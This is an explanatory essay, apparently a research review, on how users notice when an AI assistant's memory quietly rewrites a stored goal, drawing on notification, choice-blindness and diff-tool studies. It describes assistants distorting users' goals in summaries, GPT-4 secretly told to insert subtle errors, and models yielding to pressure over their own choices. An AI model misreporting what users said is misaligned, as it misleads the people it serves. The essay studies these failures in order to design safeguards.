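The browser results suggest asking less often and about more serious changes. If most requests concerned a dropped condition or a changed priority, users would have a reason to read them. Selecting those changes is difficult. The models that Liu and Zhao used to screen memory entries accepted most of the unsupported ones, so an assistant that relied on its own judgement would often fail to ask when it should. Ordinary software could apply a cruder rule and ask whenever a rewrite deletes words from a stored goal, but not when a phone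 model or delivery address changes. Some requests would still concern harmless edits, such as removing the date of a race the user has already run.

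## How the timing and form of a notification affect whether it is read

A change notification takes less effort from users than an approval request, because the new wording is already in use and needs no answer. But it protects only users who read it, notice a mistake and correct it. Studies of messages from websites and phone apps suggest that reading is the easiest of these three steps.

### Reading a notice and acting on it

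The email that a website sends after a login from a new device closely resembles ChatGPT's "Memory updated" label. Both report something that has already happened and leave the user to decide whether it is a problem. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, tested such emails on 229 people in the United States, who thought the study was about how well people rotate shapes in their minds. Everyone created an account on the study's website. A week later, 110 logged in again and got a notice about their own login. The other 119 got a notice about a login they hadn't made, apparently from California.

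Of the participants, 79 percent remembered the email, and about 90 percent of those had read or skimmed it. Most of the 119 people who were told about a stranger's login understood that someone had logged in, but only 26 (22 percent) changed their password in the two days before the study continued. When the researchers asked why they had done nothing, some said they hadn't given it much thought, and others suspected that the email was a scam. Eleven claimed that the login was their own, probably because that seemed the better answer.

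The account was worth little to them, so people might protect a real account more readily. On the other hand, it is easier to say whether you logged in on Tuesday than whether a remembered goal is still what you want.

None of the 110 people who got a notice about their own login changed their password, so the emails didn't prompt needless password changes. If memory notices work the same way, users will leave legitimate updates alone, and the main risk is that they will also fail to correct rewrites that distort their goals.

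### When the notice appears

An assistant can show a notice the moment it changes a memory, or wait until the user is less busy. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that holds notifications until the user reaches a break in their work. A small break might come when a programmer stops editing code to run it, and a large one when they leave the program to put on music.

In their experiment, 16 people spent about two hours on an open-ended task, either programming image filters or designing a leisure space for students. Each received 16 notifications. Compared with immediate delivery, holding a notification until the next break reduced frustration by 20 percent and the time people took to acknowledge it by 25 percent. The average delay was only about 90 seconds. Bailey and Konstan (2005) had found that waiting just a few seconds, until people were between tasks, could greatly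 reduce the disruption.

Iqbal and Bailey didn't measure whether people understood the notifications, and someone who acknowledges a memory notice faster may simply have dismissed it faster. Their participants preferred to get messages about their current task while they were still working on it, and general news after they had finished. A notice about the marathon goal would therefore fit best in a chat about running, after the user has read the answer and before they type the next question. If the chat is about a tax return, the assistant should delay the notice.

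Background synthesis runs outside any chat, so there is no point in a conversation at which to show the notice. Showing it when the user next opens the app may interrupt them, because people usually open an assistant to get something from it. *Not So Timely* (2025), which used data from a large Chinese push notification platform, reports that messages sent just as people turned on their phone screens reduced their use of the app that day. App use is a poor measure of whether people read a message, but the result is a reason to doubt that they are receptive whenever they pick up their phones.

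A long delay can make a notice harder to understand. In the login experiment, people who had just logged in understood their notice much better than those who received one unexpectedly, and Markert and colleagues think the short gap between the event and the message helped. A notice about an edit made overnight would have to include the missing context, for example by naming the chat that prompted the edit. Of 72 real login notices that the researchers collected, only 21 percent had a section explaining why the user had received the message.

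### Whether it interrupts

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) tested full-screen phone messages in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, which followed 23 Android users for 22 days. In the second week, participants were given a permission manager, a tool for blocking an app's access to data such as location or contacts. For the last eight days, they also got one message a day about how often their apps had accessed one kind of data.

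Participants received 125 of these messages. They opened the permission manager in response to 42 percent, chose to keep sharing the data in response to 25 percent, and ignored the remaining 33 percent, although a full-screen message is hard to miss.

Bad timing explains some of this. One participant was out for a run when the message covered their running app, and they could no longer hear how far they had gone. "I was so confused I hit back so fast it was gone," they said. Another participant, who kept getting the messages at work, once chose to keep sharing only because she had no time to deal with the message. If an assistant treated a tap like hers as agreement to a new marathon goal, it would record a decision the user never made.

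Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest notifications that cover only part of the screen and have a "remind me later" button, but they didn't test this. The login emails interrupted nobody, yet about two thirds of the people who saw them read them immediately. But those people had a reason to watch their inboxes, because they would be invited to the next paid part of the study by email.

### One at a time or in a digest

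A memory notice also competes with everything else on the phone. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of more than sixty notifications a day. The researchers tested whether grouping them helps, using an app that controlled delivery on the phones of 237 people in India. After an ordinary week, participants spent two weeks receiving notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all.

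People who got their notifications in three batches a day reported better concentration, less stress and a better mood than those who got them as usual, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. But they also worried more about missing something important. Hourly batches made almost no difference. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those who got them as usual, and no more attentive.

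The experiment by Fitz and colleagues supports grouping memory notices to spare users some interruptions. It only weakly supports a monthly digest, because nobody in the experiment waited more than 12 hours for a batch, and the researchers didn't measure how carefully people read the messages.

A better argument for a digest is that it can show the combined effect of small changes. Suppose an assistant rewrites a user's marathon goal four times in May. The first edit changes "only if my knee holds up" to "if knee allows", the second changes that to "monitoring knee", and by the fourth the condition is gone. Four separate notices would each show what looks like a reasonable abbreviation. A digest that put the first wording beside the last would show that the condition had disappeared. It could also omit edits that cancelled each other out, leaving the user less to read.

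### What the notice says about the change

The messages about app permissions worked partly because they reported totals. A single use of someone's location is unremarkable, but thousands of uses in two weeks can be alarming. All eight participants whom Almuhimedi and colleagues interviewed said the number had caught their attention, and one said, "4182 [times] are you kidding me?" People were also more likely to open the permission manager when the number was higher.

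Before the messages began, the share of participants using the permission manager fell from 39 percent on day 10 to 4 percent on day 14. Once the messages started, 22 of the 23 participants reviewed their permissions again, mostly in response to a message. Participants restricted 122 permissions in this period, including 95 after a message had led them to the manager.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of these changes people would have made anyway. Only 17 of the 125 messages led to a restriction within ten minutes, and people were less likely to open the manager the second time they got a message about the same kind of data. But about two thirds of the restrictions that followed a message concerned data it hadn't mentioned, so the messages often prompted a wider review. A notice about one goal might similarly lead a user to check the others.

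An assistant could also report a goal's accumulated effects, with a line such as "This goal has influenced 23 answers since 9 May." The count would show the user that the goal matters, but an accurate goal could influence as many answers as an inaccurate one, so the notice would also have to show the goal's wording.

Many users would not read the wording if it were behind a link, since participants opened a more detailed report for only 21 percent of the permission messages.

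### Three notices about the marathon

Suppose the March sentence was first rewritten in April, and in May background synthesis shortens the record again, to "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury". The assistant could announce the May change in any of three ways.

| Notice | Likely result | Evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Memory updated" | The user sees it and carries on | Markert and colleagues: most people read a login notice, but few acted on it | Whether people treat memory notices like login notices |
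| "Memory updated: Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury" | More users learn what the record contains, but few miss the condition | Almuhimedi and colleagues: specific figures drew attention | Whether users notice what a new wording leaves out |
| Monthly digest: "Your running goal changed in May", with the old and new wording | Fewer interruptions, and a better chance of spotting the change | Fitz and colleagues: people who got three batches a day felt less interrupted | Whether people open a monthly digest and compare the wordings |

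A user who saw only "Memory updated" would have to open the list of memories, find the entry and remember what they wrote in March to catch the error. The login emails required less effort because they contained instructions and all the necessary details, yet more than three quarters of the people who should have acted didn't.

The second notice saves the user a click, but it could also falsely reassure them. They are running, their knee is a bit sore, and they may like being called committed. The sentence doesn't remind them that they had planned to stop if the knee got worse. This notice would work better for errors that are obvious from the new wording alone, such as "Training for a triathlon".

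Of the three, only the digest shows what the rewrite removed. In May, it would show that the goal no longer mentioned October or the family. But it would not show the loss of the condition about the knee, because it would compare the new wording with April's, which already lacked that condition.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could randomly assign users to the three notices, plant one distorting rewrite and one legitimate update in each account, and count how many people reversed the rewrite and kept the update. Counting clicks would not be enough, because a user who opens every notice and approves every change would look attentive.

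### Repairing a goal after it has shaped advice

A drawback of a monthly digest is that the assistant keeps using a distorted goal until the digest arrives. If changes are spread evenly over the month, they will have been in use for about 15 days on average by then, and some for a whole month. A weekly digest would cut the average to three or four days.

How much the delay matters depends on when the missing condition becomes relevant. The marathon user asks about the sore knee in August, so a digest on 1 June could prevent the worst advice. If the knee had started hurting on 12 May, the same digest would arrive after the user had spent almost three weeks icing it and doing long runs. Goals with a close deadline or a medical condition attached need a faster notice. For other goals, users could choose the interval, since some participants in the permission study liked daily messages and others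 wanted weekly ones.

For late repair to work, a digest would need to contain at least the following:

- the source quote with its date, beside the current wording, so that the user can see losses from earlier months
- the date of each change and the chat or rule that prompted it
- links to the answers that relied on the changed goal, especially plans the user may still be following
- buttons for restoring or editing the goal on the same screen

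The links matter because restoring the March sentence doesn't change a training plan the user has already copied into their calendar. They would also be the hardest part to provide, since even ChatGPT's Sources list may be incomplete.

The buttons need to be on the same screen because people act on information less reliably after even a short delay. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the related choice undermined the notice's effect. Restored wording must also last, so the next background synthesis should treat it as the user's decision and not shorten it again.

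A digest that listed every edited preference would make a change to the marathon goal hard to spot among edits to shoe sizes and pasta sauces. People seem to want notices about only some events. In the login study, 66 percent of participants wanted to hear about suspicious activity, but only 9 percent wanted a notice for every login. A digest could list lost conditions and priorities first and leave routine updates in the edit log, although software would sometimes misjudge which changes to list first.

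Some users will skip a monthly digest. If the June digest compares the goal on 1 June with the goal on 30 June, someone who never opened the May digest will not see what changed in May. Each digest should therefore compare the current goal with the version in the last digest the user opened, however old it is.

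## Experiments in which people are shown altered versions of their own answers

A digest or an approval request protects a goal only if the user can tell that the new wording isn't what they meant. Since 2005, psychologists have tested something similar by asking people for a choice or an opinion, secretly altering the answer, and showing it back to them as their own. Many people accept the altered answer and explain why they gave it. Researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the main experiments, people caught between 9 and 50 percent of the alterations. A week later, some of those who missed one had moved towards the altered opinion.

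### A card trick with photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the experimenter held up two cards, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the participant then took the card and explained the choice.

On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, showing the other woman's face. After the participant pointed to a card, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen one with a sleeve. The participant picked up a picture of the woman they had just rejected and explained why they had chosen her.

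Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 percent, when they happened. The researchers also interviewed everyone afterwards, and counting every kind of detection raised the figure to at most 26 percent. People who had unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference.

People's explanations for swapped choices sounded as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for choices that had not been swapped. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as liking a woman's smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. This second group evidently remembered something about their original choice but still didn't notice the swap.

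Choosing between two strangers' faces has few consequences, and the participants had no earlier opinion of the faces. Later experiments used questions that people had probably thought about before.

### Reversed opinions

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues from the Swedish news.

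Some of the statements were printed on a slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden now saw the same mark beside a statement that it should be permitted. The researchers had each participant read out three answers, two of them reversed. For each answer, they restated the position in a question to make clear what the rating implied, and asked for reasons.

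The researchers counted detections generously, including any sign of noticing at the time, even a remark about having misread the statement. Afterwards, they asked increasingly pointed questions, demonstrated the trick, and also counted any reversals that participants now said had felt wrong. They left out answers at the midpoint of the scale, because reversing the statement doesn't change a neutral opinion.

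By this count, participants caught 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed news issues. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters, who read transcripts without knowing the original answers, judged that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own opinion at least once.

People caught more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly with the statement, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Reversing these extreme answers also changed them the most, from 9 to 1 for example, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a strong opinion from that of a large alteration. People who described their moral convictions as generally strong were no more likely than others to notice the reversals.

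*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment run in the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants said how they planned to vote and marked their agreement with 12 statements on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. For 113 people, the experimenter meanwhile filled in a second answer sheet that supported the other side and later stuck it over the original, altering an average of 6.8 answers per person. Another 47 people discussed their real answers.

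The experimenter asked each participant to explain about four of their altered answers, and participants corrected 22 percent of these answers. Nearly half the participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. The alterations people missed were about as large as those they caught. People who were certain of their political views or politically engaged were no better than others at catching alterations.

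The 2012 survey measured how strongly people felt about the particular statement, while the 2013 survey measured how certain they were about politics in general. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict on whether strong opinions help people notice changes. A user with a marathon goal who cares a great deal about the condition they set about their knee may therefore be more likely to notice its removal than someone who merely thinks of themselves as having clear goals.

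The election experiment also tested a summary of the participants' answers. After the discussion, the experimenter and participant added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured. For 92 percent of participants in the altered group, the total contradicted their original voting intention (or, if they were undecided, their original answers). All of them accepted the total as theirs, having already left the answers behind it uncorrected. Users could accept a memory summary in the same way, because someone who has approved "has a knee injury" and "values family" has little reason to object to a summary built from those entries.

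On a 100-millimetre scale, average voting intentions then moved 15.9 millimetres towards the altered total, compared with 1.7 in the other group. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48 percent of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions, but that figure includes the 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. About 35 percent moved between left, right and undecided. An Argentine replication, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), found no change in voting intentions, so the shift may not occur everywhere.

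### What people think a week later

The experimenters in 2012 and 2013 explained the trick soon afterwards, so they couldn't find out whether altered opinions lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before telling participants about the trick.

Participants marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet. They then went through four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale. Everyone read each statement aloud and said whether the displayed answer meant they agreed or disagreed, and how strongly. Half the participants also had to give their reasons. A "change" button stood beside every answer, and if people hesitated, the experimenter told them they could use it. The researchers counted an alteration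 as corrected when the participant pressed the button and marked a new answer.

In the first experiment, 140 people corrected 48 percent of the alterations. In the second, 232 people corrected 50 percent. They had been more confident about the answers they corrected (77 out of 100 in the second experiment) than about those they accepted (58). People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning made more corrections, but political involvement again made no difference.

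Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The researchers counted how many answers were on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the original answers.

| Original answers that had switched sides | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% and 67% | 41% and 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% and 6% | 10% and 8% |
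| Not altered | 11% and 13% | 12% and 17% |

In each cell, the first figure comes from the first experiment and the second from the replication. Between the sessions, participants spent a week with their usual news and friends, and nobody reinforced the altered opinions.

The effect is somewhat less clear than the table suggests. The researchers did not randomly assign people to accept or correct an alteration, and those who accepted had already been less sure, so their answers might have drifted more anyway. A fairer comparison is between all altered answers, including the corrected ones, and the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. On that comparison, seeing an altered answer once moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes. A week later, the average effect was modest, at about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, according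 to the coefficients the researchers report.

The shift in preference may not last for every kind of choice. Strandberg and colleagues report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a short-term shift in preferences between faces but none after a week.

### Whether to ask for reasons

An assistant could try to make users read more carefully by asking why a goal matters to them before it saves a change, but the evidence for this is mixed. In two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, participants who gave reasons for their answers corrected 53 and 56 percent of the alterations, while those who only confirmed their answers corrected 44 and 46 percent. The difference was not statistically clear once the researchers accounted for confidence and strength of opinion.

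However, when people accepted an altered answer, giving reasons for it moved them further towards it. The shift was about 1.5 times as large as among people who had only confirmed their answers, and nearly twice as large after a week. Across all the altered answers, the two groups didn't clearly differ, perhaps because the extra corrections made by people who gave reasons offset their larger shifts.

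Altered answers had some influence even on people who caught the alteration. Among those who gave reasons, people who spent longer on an altered answer before correcting it moved slightly towards it. The researchers suggest that these people had begun to argue for the false answer before they corrected it.

So an assistant that asks "What makes you a committed marathon runner?" might prompt the user to remember the condition about their knee, or it might help them convince themselves that the description fits. Asking about the condition directly, as in "Would you still run if your knee hurt?", would be safer because it doesn't invite the user to defend the new wording.

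### Why later agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the marathon user approves "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury" in May, after a quick look. In August, the assistant asks whether the description is still right, and the user says yes. The record may have influenced that answer.

Strandberg and colleagues explain their result by proposing that people partly infer their own opinions from what they have said and done, much as they infer other people's. Someone who sees an answer that seems to be theirs takes it as evidence of what they think. A stored goal can be the same kind of evidence, and the assistant's advice adds more. By August, the user has received months of answers written for a committed runner and has probably followed some of them.

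A user's memory of March could also change. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered a questionnaire about it. The researchers secretly altered some of the answers, discussed them with the participants, and gave them a second questionnaire. When participants missed an alteration, their later answers about the film tended to move towards it. The marathon user could similarly come to remember saying in March that they had a knee injury, when they had only said they were worried about one.

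If researchers measure distorting rewrites by asking users to judge a record they approved months earlier, some users will accept it because they have adopted its wording. A better test would ask users to describe the goal in their own words, including what would make them give it up, before showing them any later version. A company that asked users whether their memory summaries were accurate would have the same problem and could get a high score for inaccurate summaries.

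A dated source quote is also useful for more than helping people remember. The sentence from March shows what the user wanted before the assistant's wording could affect them. The user may still prefer the new version after rereading the old one, and has the right to choose it.

The effect of an accepted alteration can also fade. In the political experiments, more than half of the accepted alterations no longer put people on the opposite side from their original answer a week later. A user who approves a distorted goal may likewise soon go back to their earlier goal, while the record still contains the version they approved. The assistant would then have what looks like explicit consent to a goal the user held for a few days at most.

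This doesn't mean people should resist every change to their views. Strandberg and colleagues see the flexibility in their results as reasonable, and even as hopeful in a polarised society. People sometimes discover that they love running by doing it, but a user who adopts a goal because a summary misreported it has learned nothing about themselves.

An assistant can also influence a goal before storing it. Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that an AI system's writing suggestions could shift the opinions of the people using it. If a user lets the assistant help phrase their plans for the year, even the original wording may partly come from the assistant.

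### Judgements of AI text

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a preprint about the human ratings that companies use to train language models, reports the experiment closest to everyday use of AI assistants. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses side by side and picked the better one in each pair. On the next page, they saw the response they had chosen and were asked to justify their choice. For four choices per person, they instead saw the rejected response, under a heading that said they had selected it.

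Participants caught 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One participant had picked an answer that said Lucifer is called the morning star because of his association with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

An AI usually writes the text of a stored goal, as the donated ChatGPT histories showed. In this respect, stored goals resemble the text in this task but not the survey answers. Users who check a memory entry are reading wording that isn't their own, so unfamiliar phrasing isn't evidence that the entry has changed.

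But the participants probably cared little which answer about Lucifer was better, so they had little preference to defend. Their choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Alterations that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Choice between two faces | 13% at once, at most 26% in total |
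| Hall and colleagues, moral survey | Agreement with a principle or a news issue | 44% and 50%, including later claims |
| Hall and colleagues, election survey | Agreement with a political statement | 22% of those discussed |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Agreement with a political statement | 48% and 50% |
| Wu | Choice between two AI responses | 9% |

The experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but people were worst at noticing the alterations when they had only just formed the preference, and best when the question was familiar and they had to read the statement aloud. Most users of an assistant will read a request to approve a memory silently, on a phone, while trying to do something else.

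Wu also tested whether language models notice a false claim about their own earlier choice. Fifteen models picked the better of two responses and gave reasons, and Wu then calmly told them they had preferred the other one. Nine of the models almost never accepted this. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, four models became significantly easier to mislead. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5 percent of the false claims to 51.7 percent. Six models rejected nearly all the false claims either way.

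This matters if a company wants a model to check memory changes before users see them. At least some models would do this much better if they could see the user's original sentence and reasons. They might also need protection from social pressure. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pushed them to change their minds, the median model did so 91.4 percent of the time. A checking model that was so easily swayed would be of little use if the assistant presented the rewrite as an improvement.

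### Whether people fail to notice or fail to object

Some psychologists doubt that participants in these experiments are blind to the change. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. Their pupils widened during all the altered trials, whether or not they reported a problem. The paper concludes that people detect the swaps but hesitate to say so, for social or other reasons. It also found that the rate of reported detections depended strongly on details of the experimental design.

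A widened pupil can't show whether the person knew that the experimenter had handed them the wrong picture or only felt that something was odd. There was a similar trace in the Argentine replication, where people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't report the alteration.

Three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested the social explanation. Participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People may assume that a competent researcher has handed them the right picture and that any confusion is their own. This would also explain why participants in the surveys who objected usually blamed themselves for misreading the question.

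Johansson answered this kind of criticism early on, telling the British Psychological Society's website that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as an explanation. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy in the moral survey by setting no time limit and promising not to judge anyone's opinions. They also point out that participants embarrassed at being fooled had a reason to claim afterwards that they had noticed, yet half of the alterations still went uncaught. Participants in Wu's experiment worked online, with no experimenter to offend, and caught the fewest alterations.

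But online participants may not always report what they notice either. When Wu asked about the task afterwards, nine people described the swaps, although they had reported none during the task. The most likely explanation is that some people miss the change entirely, others notice something odd and dismiss it, and a few know and say nothing. The experiments don't yet provide reliable estimates of the share of people in each group.

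In all three cases, the immediate result for a stored goal is that the wrong wording stays in the record. Wu makes the same point about training data, which also contains only what people report. But the remedies differ. Clearer wording could help people who miss a change. Those with a vague doubt need an answer between "accept" and "reject", such as a "Something's off" button that brings up their original words. An assistant could also ask how sure they are, and keep the old wording for now if they give a hesitant yes.

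If people defer to a source that seems competent, they may defer to an assistant that has given them good advice for months. They may also object more freely than they would to a person, because they needn't worry about hurting anyone's feelings. Marchant and colleagues' result suggests an inexpensive experiment in which a company tells some users that memory updates sometimes lose important conditions, then checks whether they correct more updates than other users do.

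### From opinions to long-held goals

None of these experiments altered a goal that someone had pursued for months. The closest subject is probably retirement saving. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to choices about investments and pensions, and Strandberg and colleagues list it among the successful replications. But a person who picks a pension plan in a laboratory hasn't already been following that plan. Strandberg and colleagues left personal values and character traits for future work, though they expected values to be susceptible to the effect because moral principles had been.

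People might well notice more changes to a real goal than to an answer in an experiment, because they have thought about the goal, acted on it and perhaps told friends. The survey results also suggest that being confident in a particular answer helps people notice changes to it. Similarly, in the election experiment, about half of the people whose voting intention didn't change referred to their political identity or past votes. However, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found that making a choice more personally relevant didn't help young people notice a swap, so personal importance alone may not be enough.

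Other differences make a distorted goal harder to notice than an altered survey answer. Participants in these experiments saw the altered answer within minutes, whereas the marathon user would be comparing a sentence in May with something they wrote in March. The alterations in the surveys also turned agreement into disagreement. A rewritten goal usually keeps what the user wants and cares about, in this case running and their children, but omits the conditions under which they would stop.

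Flattering wording may also make people less likely to object. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) gave people in the United States false feedback that made them see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to competing candidates. The researchers note that they presented this moderation as a good thing, and that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". The marathon user might object at once if the assistant had written "Ignores knee pain to finish races" instead of "Committed marathon runner", though both describe much the same behaviour.

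Because the experiments relied on deception, they provide limited evidence about approval. Participants had no reason to expect the answers on a sheet of paper to change, and it was sensible to trust their own handwriting. A user who receives an honest approval request knows that something is about to change and that they should look for a difference. The experiments therefore more closely resemble unannounced background synthesis, especially when a user opens the memory page for another reason and reads a summary that has changed since their last visit.

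The experiments also withheld the original answer, since showing it would have revealed the alteration. Wu's participants saw both responses together when they chose, but not when they justified the choice. The low detection rates are good reason to worry that people will miss changes on any memory page or request that shows only the new wording. The experiments did not test how well people would notice a change if the March sentence appeared beside the new one with the missing words marked.

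## Trials of tools that help people review changes

A review tool can show people both versions and mark what changed, which the choice blindness experiments did not do. In trials, marking the changes made them much easier to count, but people still accepted most of the wrong ones. Warnings and a second review helped more than marking did.

### What a diff marks

A typical diff program looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both versions. It leaves those words alone and marks the rest, usually with deletions crossed out in red and additions in green.

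The number of words a diff marks is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. If an assistant changes "Will not run if the knee hurts" to "Will run if the knee hurts", the diff marks one word, but the goal is reversed. If the assistant instead writes "Any knee pain means pulling out", the diff marks every word except "knee", although the user would do the same thing on race day.

The marathon record falls between these extremes. When "Training for an October marathon; has a knee injury; values family" becomes "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury", the diff crosses out seven of the eleven old words and adds three. The crossed-out words include "October" and "family", so a careful user could catch both losses. The condition about the knee was lost earlier, so the diff can't show that loss.

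Comparing the new wording with the March sentence would show the condition again, but a word-by-word diff would cross out 20 of the 22 words the user wrote. Seeing that nearly everything had changed wouldn't help the user much.

*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revisions, contrasts this kind of matching with a method that pairs phrases by meaning. For the marathon, this method could show "only if my knee holds up" next to "managing a knee injury", and "time with my kids comes first" next to an empty space. The changes would be far easier to judge. But a language model would probably have to pair the phrases, and it might treat "managing a knee injury" as a fair summary of the condition and mark the two as equivalent.

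### Whether people catch errors in marked text

Marking edits helps people see that something has changed. In *AInimation*, Wu and Masson (2026) had 16 people read a text and then look at an AI's corrected version. In one condition, deleted characters faded out on a red background and new ones faded in on green. In the other, the corrected text appeared without animation and stayed on screen for the same total time. Participants then estimated how many words the AI had removed and added. Their combined error averaged 1.88 words with the animation and 7.75 without it.

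Judging changes is harder than counting them. In another of their experiments, participants rated how sure they were that the AI had followed an instruction, and the animations raised their confidence by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. The AI had followed every instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have become less confident when it hadn't. If the animations raised confidence in those cases too, they would do harm.

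Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) measured errors in a trial of an editing program called InkSync, reported in *Beyond the Chat*. They asked 35 people to customise emails for an invented travel agency with help from GPT-4. The researchers had secretly told the model to include subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. InkSync showed each suggestion in the email as a marked edit that the participant could accept or dismiss.

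With InkSync's marking alone, participants kept 23.4 percent of the inaccurate edits out of their emails. In a second task, InkSync also warned them when an edit introduced new information and offered web searches to check it. They then kept out 43.5 percent, but still accepted more than half of the errors.

In the third task, an audit, participants reviewed an email that someone had edited earlier in the study. All the AI's contributions were highlighted, and participants labelled each one as verified, incorrect or uncertain. When an email went through both the warnings and an audit, people prevented or detected 73 percent of the inaccurate edits.

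The trial didn't include a version without marked changes, so it can't show how much the marking helped. The measure also counts only inaccurate edits, so it can't show whether the warnings made people reject accurate ones too. And participants had no personal stake in whether a stranger got good advice about Madagascar. Still, the results suggest that most people will accept a plausible error even when the program marks the exact words that changed, unless it also gives them a reason to check.

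Checking a stored goal should be quicker than checking an edit in InkSync, where users spent an average of 44 seconds on each check, usually with a web search. The marathon user would only need to read what they wrote in March. But InkSync warns about information that an edit adds. It could flag "has a knee injury", which the user never said, but would probably miss the deletion of the words that put the children first. A warning for goals would also have to cover information that an edit removes.

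The benefit of the audit is some evidence in favor of having users review their goals in a monthly digest, when they aren't in the middle of asking about something else. The benefit may be smaller for personal goals, because the same person would do both reviews and could approve the same mistake twice.

### Trusting the proposal

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a system's proposal over one's own check. *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of a program for writing long documents with AI help, gives an example. The program highlighted its changes and asked users to confirm them before it applied them. One participant said the highlighting reduced the time and effort of editing, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

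*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers made substantially fewer edits to abstracts written by AI than to those written by people. The difference came mainly from properties of the text, such as readability, and not from the researchers' beliefs about AI. People with doctorates edited the AI's abstracts more than others did, while frequent use of AI had no clear effect.

Fewer edits may simply mean that the text needed less work. But smooth wording could cause trouble when people review a goal. "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury" reads better than most notes people write to themselves, and a user who checks only the wording will find nothing to fix.

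### Semantic Commit

A change to one stored item can make others wrong, and a diff of the changed item won't show this. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this problem. When a user adds a new fact or wish to a list that an AI relies on, such as a personal assistant's memory or a game's design, the tool looks for existing items that may no longer fit.

The tool first turns the list into a network of the people, things and ideas that the items mention. When the user enters something new, the tool uses the network to find related items, and a language model judges whether each one conflicts with the new information. Clear conflicts appear in red and possible ones in pink, and the user can hover over an item to read the model's reasoning.

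In one example, a student who has just bought cryptocurrency wants the assistant's memory to reflect this. The tool flags an entry saying the student likes Warren Buffett's investment strategies, because Buffett is a well-known critic of cryptocurrency. A search for shared words would probably have missed this entry.

Users can start in two ways. "Check for Conflicts" only highlights the items a change would affect, so users can see its extent before anything is rewritten. "Make Change" also proposes new wording, which users can accept, edit or undo item by item.

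Vaithilingam and colleagues deliberately made the tool oversensitive because users in early tests with nine people considered a missed conflict a disaster but felt they could skim past a false alarm. On four small sets of test cases, the tool found 1.6 times as large a share of the true conflicts as a simpler method that gave a model the whole list at once, but more of its warnings were false.

In the main study, 12 people each updated two 30-item lists. One described a computer game set on Mars, and the other was an assistant's memory of a student's finances. They used Semantic Commit for one list and ChatGPT's Canvas, an editor that can rewrite a whole document on request, for the other. For each list, they had to incorporate three new pieces of information and leave unrelated items unchanged.

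Six participants always started by checking for conflicts, and five of them then made only local edits. Another five always started with "Make Change" and reviewed the results. With Canvas, most participants asked for rewrites of the whole document. Canvas missed every conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of those, participants accepted the result without checking further. In eight others, it replaced or heavily altered the contents, and the researchers had to tell participants to restore an earlier version.

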